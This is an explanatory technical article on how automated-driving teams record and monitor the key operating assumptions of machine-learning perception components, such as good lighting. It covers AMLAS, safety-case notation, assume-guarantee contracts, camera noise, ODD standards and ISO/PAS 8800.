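# Recording and Monitoring the Operating Assumptions of Machine-Learning Components in Automated Driving

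## The classifier, the vehicle and the case for their safety

Automated vehicles recognise pedestrians, cars and road signs with machine-learning (ML) components, which engineers train on data instead of programming with hand-written rules. Every such component relies on assumptions about its camera, the roads it will encounter, and the weather and light on them. Showing that the vehicle is safe includes recording those assumptions and checking during driving whether they still hold.

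Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a team developing an object classifier, a component that labels what appears in a camera image, for example as "pedestrian" or "car". The team assumes that the vehicle will use the classifier only in good lighting. This assumption may reflect what the sensors can do, how people used earlier systems, or which images the team had for training and testing. The system is later used in low light. The software hasn't changed since it passed its tests, and it still labels every image, but the labels may no longer meet the classifier's safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues call good lighting a key assumption. The assurance of the component depends on it, so the developers have to recognise and record it.

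### From the camera to the brakes

A classifier can cause harm only through the chain of components that follow it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain for a typical automated vehicle.

The chain starts with a camera. One frame of ordinary high-definition video has 1920 by 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or more than six million numbers. Pre-processing software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image for the object detector. Evening out the light helps with a dim image, but it can't restore detail the camera didn't capture. Conceptually, the detector works in two steps. It first puts a box around each object in the frame, using four coordinates to fix the corners. It then passes the contents of each box to a classifier, such as the one in the lighting example,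 which assigns a label.

The labelled boxes go into an object database, together with information from other channels such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The database tracks each object and estimates its position and path. Its capacity is finite, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others. A decision component derives an action from the current state of the database, and control electronics carry out the action through the brakes, accelerator and steering.

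Paterson and colleagues use stop signs to show how an error passes along this chain. If the detector misses a sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it detects a sign but puts it in the wrong place, a car on a motorway may stop abruptly for a sign that applies only to exiting traffic. A classifier can also confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one.

Later components can compensate for some of these errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required accuracy of 80% on every frame. A camera captures many frames of the same object, so the system uses the majority result from a series of them. Another of their systems ignores a pedestrian's disappearance if it lasts only a few frames, since real pedestrians don't vanish. Both methods work best when the errors are scattered across frames. Darkness affects every frame in a series in much the same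 way, so a majority vote offers far less protection against the errors it causes.

### Learning from examples

Developers usually build the detector and the classifier by supervised learning, which means finding a function from examples. The training set consists of *n* pairs, T = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an image, given as a list of pixel values, and each y is its correct label, which a person has usually attached. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* gives the correct label for any image, y = f(x), and they want a function *h* that approximates it. A loss function measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the correct labels, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters of *h* until the loss is small. The developers want *h* to generalise, which means that it should also work on images that are not in T.

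For conventional software, engineers write a specification and can then check the program against it. Nobody knows how to write a specification that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, which is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. Developers use a representative set of data instead, so the requirements on the component are left implicit in the data. Hawkins and colleagues see why this appeals to developers, but they consider it a serious difficulty for safety, because accidents are rare and developers must still show, against concrete requirements, that the system controls the risk of them. The data can also introduce assumptions that nobody has stated. If every image in T shows a street in daylight, the team has in effect specified a daylight classifier, even if none of its documents mention daylight.

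### Hazards, operating conditions and safety cases

Safety engineers begin with the whole vehicle. A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Engineers have several established methods for hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards and the failures that could cause them. They use the results to set safety requirements for the vehicle. They then derive requirements for each ML component from how it could contribute to a hazard, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes.

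Paterson and colleagues illustrate such a derivation with stop signs. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then need to know how many signs the vehicle will meet in that distance, how many frames of each sign the camera will deliver, and how far away the vehicle must detect a sign to stop without heavy braking. The resulting requirement is that the detector correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. These figures are illustrative and not a standard. The derivation already assumes a lot, including a maximum speed and worst-case braking on a bad road.

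A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, including the type of road, the weather and the light. For example, an ODD might be motorways in dry weather by day. Paterson and colleagues note that engineers need a complete description of the ODD to work out how the vehicle should behave, and that how to assure completeness is still a research question.

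Assurance is justified confidence that a component or system is safe enough in a stated context. Developers justify that confidence with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Paterson and colleagues write that the arguments in a safety case "only hold when these contexts also hold", so a safety case for a classifier in good light does not apply to the same classifier at night. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) explains that the related term "assurance case" also covers other properties, such as security. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

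### Who takes over

If the light fails, much depends on whether a person in the vehicle is ready to drive. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 means no automation, and the other levels differ in the roles the design gives the human and the system.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
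|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, while it is engaged | The person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system itself |
| 5 | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | The system itself |

The level of automation doesn't depend on what the driver actually does. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has the job of watching the road, even if they neglect it. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it operates only for a moment.

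At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to notice whatever it misses. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, gave General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as examples in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She rejected the industry's informal term "Level 2-Plus", saying that a vehicle can't perform the complete driving task and also need a person to watch for failures.

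At Level 3 the person may attend to other things but must respond to a takeover request, the system's call to resume driving. Wendling added the condition that the system must manage time-critical situations itself and call the driver afterwards. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle may simply stop in its lane, an example given in the equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Some Level 3 vehicles may be able to pull over by themselves, but they can't guarantee it, for instance on a bridge without a shoulder. A Level 4 system must guarantee that it can bring the vehicle to a safer state without human help, by what engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre.

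These differences matter in an example from Hawkins and colleagues, in which a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector that its developers assume will work only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when the level drops too low. This fits Level 3, although the car has to cope with the failing light until the driver takes over. In a Level 2 car the driver should already be watching the road, and a Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive. For now, a driver is nearly always present. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, advises that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

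### AMLAS and its six stages

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a procedure for building the safety case of a single ML component. Researchers at the University of York published it as guidance in February 2021, and the 2025 journal version adds the worked stop-sign example. Developers follow it alongside their ordinary work and return to earlier stages as needed, for example when a test reveals conditions in which the model fails.

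The safety engineers supply most of the inputs to AMLAS: the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and descriptions of its operating environment and architecture. The developers describe what the component is for. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's requirements are correct, and the vehicle's safety case must show that they are.

What comes out is a body of evidence and, from each stage, a piece of the argument:

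1. Scoping yields the safety requirements that fall to the component, such as the 95% of frames within 80 metres.
2. The requirements stage turns these into ML safety requirements, which are measurable demands on the model. For stop signs, one of them is a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, locating and labelling objects) of at least 0.90. A robustness requirement then demands the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, from bright to dark.
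3. Data management produces three separate data sets, for development, for internal testing and for verification.
4. Model learning produces the trained model and a log of the choices that the developers made on the way.
5. Verification produces test results on data that played no part in development, with deliberately difficult cases among them.
6. Deployment puts the model into the vehicle's hardware and tests it there. The 2025 version also has the team keep a log of deployment assumptions.

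The team in the lighting example could have followed the approach used for the stop-sign detector by including darkness in the robustness requirement, adding night images to the data and testing accordingly. Instead, it assumed good light, which saves a lot of work but makes the safety case depend on ensuring that the classifier is not used in the dark.

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the ML component and focus on offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the component goes into service. Paterson and colleagues also consider only conventional components, such as the convolutional neural networks that classify images, and exclude generative AI such as large language models. Other researchers have since gone beyond these limits. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns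 for VLA-based driving systems* covers vehicles that run on vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to produce driving actions.

Evidence that AMLAS works in practice is still limited. Independent researchers have used it to write a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and it has also been applied to wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. Paterson and colleagues describe their own evaluation as under way. They leave open, among other questions, how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and test evidence valid for as long as the component is in use.

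## What a key assumption is and where it comes from

A key assumption is a condition that developers assume holds whenever an ML component is in use, and without which the component's assurance is no longer valid. Hawkins and colleagues write that if the condition fails in operation, the model may not behave as development and testing led people to expect.

Violating a key assumption may not cause an error. A classifier that its developers tested only in good light could keep labelling pedestrians correctly long after sunset. Using it then still violates the assumption of good light, because nobody has evidence that it will remain accurate. A classifier can also miss a pedestrian at noon without a violation. An example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues sets a minimum accuracy of 0.93 for spotting people, which allows for some errors.

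### Other statements about light

Safety documents contain several kinds of statement that look like key assumptions. The invented examples below all concern light.

| Statement | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The classifier shall label 93% of pedestrians correctly in good light | The team that builds the classifier |
| ODD limit | The car drives itself only between sunrise and sunset | The designers, who choose it |
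| Context of a claim | "Good light" means at least the light level of the test images | The author of the safety case |
| Assumption of use | The buyer will switch the detector off in the dark | The supplier states it and the vehicle maker makes it true |
| Key assumption | The light is good whenever the classifier is in use | Nobody, until someone takes on the job of checking it |

Software engineers have long discussed the border between assumptions and requirements. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by Zave and Jackson. Domain assumptions D describe the surroundings, regardless of what the machine does. Requirements R are what people want to be true once the machine is running, and the specification S is what the machine must do to bring that about. The relation D, S ⊨ R means that if D holds and the machine meets S, then R follows.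 In the paper's example, R is that pedestrians can cross the road safely, S is that the car detects the crossing and brakes, and D includes the assumption that the crossing is visible. The car does nothing to make the crossing visible, so if fog hides it, R can fail even though S looked correct.

A statement can move from one category to another. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to discover implicit assumptions while writing the ML safety requirements. The team must then either add them to the description of the operating environment or turn them into further requirements. For example, the assumption that the light is good becomes a requirement once engineers have to build a switch that turns the classifier off in the dark.

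A key assumption is a dependency of one component, unlike an ODD limit, which is a decision about the whole vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives the ODD for a trajectory planner, the software that works out a car's path. The ODD covers German motorways without pedestrians or bicycles, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, wind below about 74 km/h and speeds up to 130 km/h. The paper separately lists assumptions about the vehicle, for example that it has no trailer or roof rack. The ODD sets no limit on light, so a detector that needs good light could operate outside its tested conditions at night while the car stays within its ODD.

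Context determines what a claim in a safety case means. "The classifier meets its requirements in good light" is still true after nightfall, but it no longer applies to the car's driving conditions. Using it to support the broader claim that the car recognises pedestrians requires the assumption that the light is good, and the safety case should include that assumption.

Assumptions of use arise because suppliers often build a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier replaces the missing information about the vehicle with justified assumptions and derives the part's safety requirements from them, as Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains. The constraints on using the part go into a safety manual, according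 to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry. The company that builds the part into a system must verify and fulfil every assumption of use, according to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip. The engineering firm Embitel describes three options for when an assumption doesn't fit the vehicle: accept a harmless difference, change the vehicle's definition or safety concept, or change the part.

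A vehicle maker can fulfil an assumption about computing speed by choosing a fast enough computer, and the assumption then holds until someone changes the hardware. If the assumption is that the light is good, the maker can only restrict the detector to times when it is, and the light can change while the car is moving.

### Assumptions as one half of a contract

Burton and colleagues proposed in 2017 that developers treat the safety demands on an ML component as a contract, in which the component guarantees G provided that assumption A holds. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* counts this among the earlier approaches to assuring ML in automated driving. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the contract as a formula:

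∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

If an input satisfies the assumption A, the ML system's output for that input must satisfy the guarantee G. For a pedestrian detector, A might be that the camera has a well-lit view, and G that the detector never misses a pedestrian within 50 metres for more than two frames in a row.

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so in the dark the detector satisfies this contract even if it misclassifies every pedestrian.

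Burton points out that nobody can prove the formula for all inputs to a realistic system. Engineers estimate a failure rate instead, and they count only the inputs that satisfy A:

λ = (number of inputs where A holds and G fails) / (number of inputs where A holds)

The success rate 1 − λ, where λ is the failure rate on inputs that meet the assumptions, must exceed an agreed acceptance criterion. Suppose a detector is assumed to operate in good light, and it fails on 90 of 9,000 images taken in good light and 400 of 1,000 taken in the dark. Then λ is 90/9,000, or 1%, because the failures in the dark aren't counted. That figure is accurate if the detector is used only in good light, but badly misleading if it is also used in the dark. Burton adds that developers need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but he doesn't develop it.

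Contracts can also show how an assumption spreads through a vehicle, because one component's guarantee is often the next one's assumption. Conrad and Schildbach's planner relies on a complete list of moving objects every 50 milliseconds, with a reliable prediction of their movements for the next six seconds. They assume nothing about particular sensors, but if the detector that produces the list guarantees completeness only in good light, the planner also depends on good light.

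Control engineers have a more formal version, called a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes it as a map from each true state of the vehicle to a set of outputs that the perception module may produce. The set must include the module's actual outputs throughout E′, a stated part of the environment. E′ plays the same role as A, since the contract need not hold outside it. Researchers have built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and automated landing.

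Engineers can also work backwards from the requirement on the whole system. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes a method that combines this requirement with what is known about the system's conventional parts to derive the weakest assumptions about the ML component that would still be enough to meet the requirement. These assumptions don't depend on any actual detector, so the team still has to find out in which conditions its own detector satisfies them.

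### How a camera loses information

Hawkins and colleagues trace the good-light assumption to three possible sources. The first is the capability of the sensors, since cameras need enough light to form a clear image.

Each pixel collects photons during the exposure. They arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from frame to frame. This variation is noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. With 10,000 photons, the noise is about 100, or 1% of the signal. With a hundredth of the light, the pixel collects 100 photons and the noise is about 10, or 10% of the signal.

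Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 5% brighter than the wall behind it. In the brighter scene, coat and wall differ by about 500 photons per pixel, well above the noise. In the dimmer scene they differ by 5, which is half the noise. The sensor's electronics add more noise, which matters most when the counts are small. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal. Averaging over many pixels helps, but a distant pedestrian covers only a few.

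A longer exposure lets the camera collect more photons but increases motion blur. For example, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. If the car carrying it turns at 20 degrees per second, the scene shifts by less than a pixel during an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, but by 21 pixels during one of 1/30 of a second. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away covers about 23 pixels, so the blur at the longer exposure is nearly as wide as the person.

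Strong light can saturate a pixel, which holds only a limited charge and records plain white beyond that limit. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest signal it can record and the weakest it can separate from noise. Engineers usually express it in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ of the ratio. A pixel that saturates at 10,000 electrons and has a noise floor of 5 electrons covers a ratio of 2,000 to 1, or 66 decibels. Car sensors often combine several exposures to reach about 120 decibels, or a million to one, but an object that moves between exposures may appear with a double outline.

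High dynamic range does little against glare, because the light scatters before it reaches the sensor. Light from a low sun or oncoming headlights scatters in the lens and on a dirty windscreen, spreading a bright haze over the dark parts of the image. "Good light" therefore includes several conditions, among them enough light for a short exposure and no strong source shining into the lens, and a single brightness reading can't cover them all.

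### Past use and past data

Reused components carry over assumptions from their earlier uses. Suppose a car maker wants to use a pedestrian detector that has worked well for years in delivery vans, but the vans drove only during office hours. ISO 26262 lets manufacturers use a part's service record as evidence, and *Road vehicles*, ISO's guidelines to the standard, includes an example of such a "proven in use" argument. The vans' record may cover many thousands of hours, but hardly any of those hours were in the dark.

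The detector's settings come from the same daytime work. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that sets a classification threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a chosen number. A threshold that suits clean daytime images may not suit noisy night ones, and an engineer who sees the threshold without the development log can't tell which images were used to set it. Nobody at the van company had to decide to limit the detector to daytime, because the vans drove only in the daytime.

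Data can introduce an assumption even when the team has thought about darkness. Suppose 5% of the images in a test set show night scenes, and a classifier labels 98% of the day images and 70% of the night images correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%, which meets a requirement of 95%. In a car that does half its driving at night, the same classifier would score 84%. The team implicitly assumed that night would be as rare on the road as in its test set.

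Burton points out that a measured failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and that nobody can fully describe this distribution for automated driving. He advises teams to choose test inputs that reflect the distribution they expect in the ODD. The share of night images, for example, is then at least a deliberate choice that others can question.

### Assuming darkness away or testing for it

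A team that notices its component depends on light can keep that as an assumption or write a robustness requirement that covers darkness. For a vehicle that drives at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues pair such a requirement with one that the data include images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting.

In the contract, the robustness requirement widens A, so the team has to show that G holds for many more inputs. That may be impossible, because training can't recover a pedestrian the camera didn't capture. The team might then add an infrared camera or accept a weaker G at night, such as a shorter detection distance combined with a lower speed. Keeping the assumption avoids this work at first, but the vehicle later needs a way to detect darkness and respond safely, and the owner loses the function every evening.

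Bennaceur and colleagues tried both kinds of repair in a driving simulator, with fog instead of darkness. Their car used a standard object detector, trained on a general collection of photographs, to trigger the brakes when a pedestrian crossed. With the simulator's fog set to 50%, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. After the team trained it further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, successful braking in the fog rose from 0% to 100%. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because there were very few runs (five for each type of pedestrian in the original fog test) and the extra training images came from the same simulator as the tests.

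They also made two changes without modifying the model. First, they had the car brake gently from a detection confidence of 30% and fully above 85%, which cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs). Second, they added explicit visibility limits to the ODD, which amounts to revising D in the relation D, S ⊨ R.

Revising D is the easiest repair to abuse because it can make the relation true again without any change to the car. It helps only if the car stays out of the fog. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this abuse by asking whether a failure occurred under plausible operating conditions. They treat 50% fog as plausible, so they count the missed children as genuine failures. They take extreme fog as a sign that nobody had properly set the limits of the domain. People have to judge which conditions are plausible, and a team under pressure to ship has a reason to rule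 out those in which the car fails.

A robustness requirement doesn't remove all assumptions, because it covers only a limited range of conditions. A team that tests at night, for example, still assumes that the headlights work. Hawkins and colleagues let teams generate images of an object under simulated lighting if they can justify that the simulation reflects reality well enough. The assurance then depends on simulated darkness being sufficiently like real darkness.

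### Dusk, tunnels, low sun and street lamps

In Hawkins and colleagues' lighting examples, the object classifier needs "good lighting conditions" and the pedestrian detector needs "daylight conditions". These are equivalent on an ordinary afternoon but differ in some situations.

Both wordings are vague at dusk. On a clear evening at middle latitudes, the light falls roughly a hundredfold in the half hour after sunset, and there is no natural point at which it stops being good. The definition of a key assumption helps a little because it refers to the assurance. The violation begins when the light falls below the range the evidence covers, even if the classifier would still work correctly for another ten minutes. A team can't locate this point unless it recorded the light levels in its test images.

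A tunnel at noon counts as "daylight" if the word refers to the time of day, and a car whose ODD is "daytime driving" is still within its ODD there. But the light inside may be far dimmer than in any of the tests. At the entrance and exit, the camera also has to adjust its exposure within moments, and the bright opening may exceed its dynamic range. These conditions violate the good-light assumption even though the car is within its ODD.

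When the sun is low on a clear day, the light level is high, but glare leaves both the driver and the camera barely able to see. If the recorded assumption is "brightness above a set level", it still holds. But the assurance also depended on the absence of glare, which nobody wrote down. This suggests that the team has a second key assumption. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test in which images with bright sunlight had a higher failure rate than the rest, and they suggest collecting more images of that kind.

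On a well-lit city street at night, the camera may get enough light for a clean image, but a detector trained only on daytime scenes would face headlights, illuminated signs and people lit from several sides at once. The assumption of "good light" then holds if it means enough light for the sensor, but fails if it means light like that in the training data. Driving on such streets should count as a violation of the assumption until someone has tested the detector there, even if it seems to do well.

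An end-to-end driving network has no classifier to attach the assumption to, because a single network turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking. The vision-language-action models covered by *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* raise the same problem. The definition still works if the whole network counts as the ML component, since its developers' evidence also comes from certain lighting conditions. But G has to change, because "Find every pedestrian within 50 metres" has no direct equivalent. The guarantee becomes something like "keep clear of pedestrians", which is harder to measure and depends on speed, road surface and other traffic as well as light.

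The formal methods differ in how well they apply to end-to-end networks. The definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* requires a perception module with its own outputs, so it can't apply directly to a network that exposes none. Bennaceur and colleagues judge a simulated run by what the car does, such as braking late or hitting someone. Their method could in principle work for an end-to-end network, but they demonstrated it only on a car with a separate detector. In such a car, an engineer can examine a failed run in fog and see that the detector missed a child. An end-to-end network may offer no such intermediate result, which makes it harder to discover that the assumption about visibility failed.

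### Finding the assumptions nobody stated

Every ML component depends on countless conditions, and the great majority don't need an entry in a safety case. A practical test is to suppose that a condition is false and ask whether the evidence still supports every ML safety requirement. If it doesn't, the assumption is key. This test also includes conditions that will never fail, such as objects obeying gravity. Teams can leave those out and focus on conditions that could plausibly change. Conrad and Schildbach's assumption that the car has no roof rack is worth recording because an owner could easily fit one.

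The test works only on conditions that someone has thought of. One way to find others is to look for gaps in the data. Hawkins and colleagues take a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes and combine the classes with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check would show, for example, that the data has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Full coverage is unrealistic for most systems, so the development team has to explain why each gap is harmless, and if it can't explain one, it has found an assumption.

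Hawkins and colleagues also want the details of the verification data hidden from the developers, and they want other people to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Someone who didn't build the classifier is more likely to test it at a tunnel entrance, for example.

Reviewers can examine the safety case's argument for the same purpose. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends using the argument to check completeness, because it has to explain how the team arrived at its assumptions. A reviewer can ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about where the vehicle will be used, and whether the supplier has considered how its component will fit into the vehicle. Both companies could easily overlook an assumption about light.

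Bennaceur and colleagues automate part of the search. They write a grammar, a set of rules that combines road users, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios, and an evolutionary algorithm favours scenarios in which the simulated car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason. When the team grouped the failures by what they had in common, they found three groups: small pedestrians, poor contrast or cluttered backgrounds, and fog. They traced the last two to the assumption that the pedestrian is visible, which had been in the model from the start, though nobody had specified what it meant in practice.

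The search covers only what the grammar contains, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that it is complete. The reported experiments concentrated on pedestrian size, clothing and weather. If nobody has put low sun into the grammar, the algorithm will never generate it. Developers will therefore discover some assumptions only when the vehicle is on the road. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, recommends that developers derive safety requirements partly from weaknesses they identify during operation.

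## How key assumptions are recorded

Once a team has found a key assumption, it has to record it in the safety argument, where later engineers will look for it, and state it as a measurable limit that they can check. A remark in a developer's notes that "the light is good" is inadequate because later engineers will not look there and "good" does not give them a limit to measure.

### Claims, context and assumptions in a diagram

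Safety engineers often draw the argument of a safety case in the standardised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Paterson and colleagues use it for the argument of every AMLAS stage. The main elements of GSN are below, with invented examples.

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | The classifier meets its safety requirements on the road |
| Strategy | The way smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately about development and deployment |
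| Context | Information that fixes what a claim means | The description of the operating environment |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on without supporting it | The light is good whenever the classifier is in use |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why these test images represent the road |
| Solution | Evidence | The test report |

Engineers read the diagram downwards from the top claim. Each claim either rests on smaller claims, and finally on evidence, or is marked as still lacking support. AMLAS supplies these diagrams as patterns with blanks in curly brackets, such as {ML component}, for the team to fill in.

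The choice between a goal and an assumption matters for lighting. An assumption needs nothing beneath it in the diagram, so a team that draws "the light is good" as an assumption has a finished diagram, even though nobody has shown that the light will be good. If the team instead draws the goal "The vehicle does not rely on the classifier in poor light", the diagram stays incomplete until someone supplies evidence, such as tests of the mechanism that detects poor light.

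### Where AMLAS puts the lighting assumption

AMLAS labels its documents with letters and its claims with numbers. The argument starts in the scoping stage with claim G1.1, that the ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Four documents give the context for this claim: the environment description [B], the system description [C], the description of the component [D] and the allocated safety requirements [E].

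The scoping pattern also contains an element called A1.1, which records the assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers have correctly identified the requirements they passed down to the component. The lighting assumption is recorded in the context instead. [B] gives the range of light in which the vehicle will drive, and [C] describes the camera and anything that switches the classifier off. In the daylight-only pedestrian detector from Hawkins and colleagues, the environment description defines the light level at which the car hands back control.

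The assumption comes up again in the deployment stage. In the 2021 version, claim G6.6 is that the vehicle's design is robust to erroneous behaviour, and Hawkins and colleagues want the argument for this claim to cover assumptions that may become invalid during operation. Two other claims support G6.6. Claim G6.8 is that the vehicle monitors for the erroneous behaviour the team has identified, and claim G6.9 is that it responds acceptably. For the daylight-only detector, the evidence could be tests of the light sensor for G6.8 and trials in which drivers take back control at dusk for G6.9.

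The wording of G6.8 doesn't cover nightfall, because nightfall isn't erroneous behaviour by any component. A team could support the claim with evidence about strange outputs from the classifier without mentioning light levels. The guidance around the pattern partly closes this gap by requiring measures that check the key assumptions throughout operation and mechanisms that reduce the risk if an assumption fails.

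The 2021 version of AMLAS has no separate document for assumptions. Its deployment stage produces an erroneous behaviour log [DD], integration test results [FF] and the deployment argument [HH]. Hawkins and colleagues call it crucial to record the lighting assumption, but only in an example, and examples in AMLAS only clarify. The binding instructions are those containing the word "shall". One of these requires the environment to be defined explicitly in [B], so a team could follow every binding instruction and still leave the assumption in the middle of a long environment description.

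Paterson and colleagues changed this in 2025. Their deployment stage begins with a deployment assumptions log, which covers the computing hardware, the type of sensors and the software libraries. They also call for a record of the inputs the model is likely to receive in operation, and of how the team will detect use outside the component's safe scope. The lighting assumption belongs with these inputs. They add a claim, G6.4, that any violation of a deployment assumption during operation will be acceptably managed, with the log as its context.

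The label [DD], which used to refer to the erroneous behaviour log, now refers to the new log, and G6.6 is now the claim that the integration tests have passed. A safety case that cites an AMLAS label should therefore also give the AMLAS version.

### Turning "good lighting" into a number

The obvious quantity to record for lighting is illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. Direct summer sun gives about 100,000 lux, ordinary street lighting 10 or 20, and a full moon a fraction of one. The record also needs to state where the light is measured and in which direction, because a light sensor behind the windscreen mostly measures the sky, while a pedestrian detector depends on the light that reaches the pedestrian, who may be standing in the shade of a bridge.

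Standards define terms for describing light. BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883, a taxonomy for ODDs, in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. PAS 1883 divides illumination into day, night or low ambient light, cloudiness and artificial light, and its daytime attributes include the height and position of the sun. A team working through these headings can discover that it has written nothing about low sun or street lamps. But a heading such as "day" doesn't specify how much light a particular camera needs.

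Test procedures give more precise numbers. The US safety standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires ambient light of at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests with pedestrians and at most 0.2 lux for tests in the dark, where the car uses its headlights. A system could pass both without any test results from the light levels in between, a 10,000-fold range that includes much of dusk and most lit streets.

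A limit for a key assumption should come from the component's own evidence. Suppose a classifier must label 93% of pedestrians correctly, and the team has measured the illuminance at the pedestrian for every test image. The results in this table are invented.

| Illuminance at the pedestrian | Test images | Labelled correctly | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 lux | 4,000 | 97% | 96.5% |
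| 2,000 to 10,000 lux | 2,000 | 96% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 lux | 1,000 | 94% | 92.6% |
| Below 1,000 lux | 50 | 96% | 88.6% |

The last column gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method to account for chance in a limited sample of images. Only the two brightest bands have a lower end above 93%, so the team can defend a limit of 2,000 lux. Between 1,000 and 2,000 lux the classifier scored 94%, but with 1,000 images its true rate could plausibly be below the requirement. The 96% in the darkest band is very weak evidence because it comes from only 50 images. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, but successive frames of the same pedestrian are not, so a real team would need more data than the table suggests.

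Once the team has a numerical limit, it can write the assumption as a rule that software can evaluate, such as "illuminance ≥ 2,000 lux". ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle development and testing, is working on a machine-readable format for ODDs called OpenODD. With such a format, engineers can use the same rule to select test scenarios and to configure a runtime monitor, which checks the assumption during driving, without copying the limit between documents by hand.

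### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, the AI safety specification for road vehicles, was published in December 2024. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, Hawkins (2025) applies part of the specification to a stop-sign detector like the one in the 2025 version of AMLAS.

Recording the assumptions starts with an input space definition, which has two parts. The semantic part describes the world in which the vehicle has to operate safely, and follows the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic part describes the data that reach the component, including the size and resolution of the images. Poor light can appear in the semantic part as low illuminance on the road, and in the syntactic part as a dim, noisy image. Keeping the two parts separate helps because a faulty camera can deliver a dim image even in bright daylight.

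Developers must trace each refined safety requirement to a requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. If the component meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, they must also tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. The resulting document lists the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect. The lighting assumption fits naturally in this document because the engineers who receive it can restrict the vehicle's operation. AMLAS had no equivalent in 2021.

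Hawkins also describes how the software that prepares the images can enforce such an assumption by rejecting any that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage. The ML component can then rely on certain properties of the images it receives, and a rejected image could trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. Someone still has to choose the rejection threshold, and the use case gives no figure for it.

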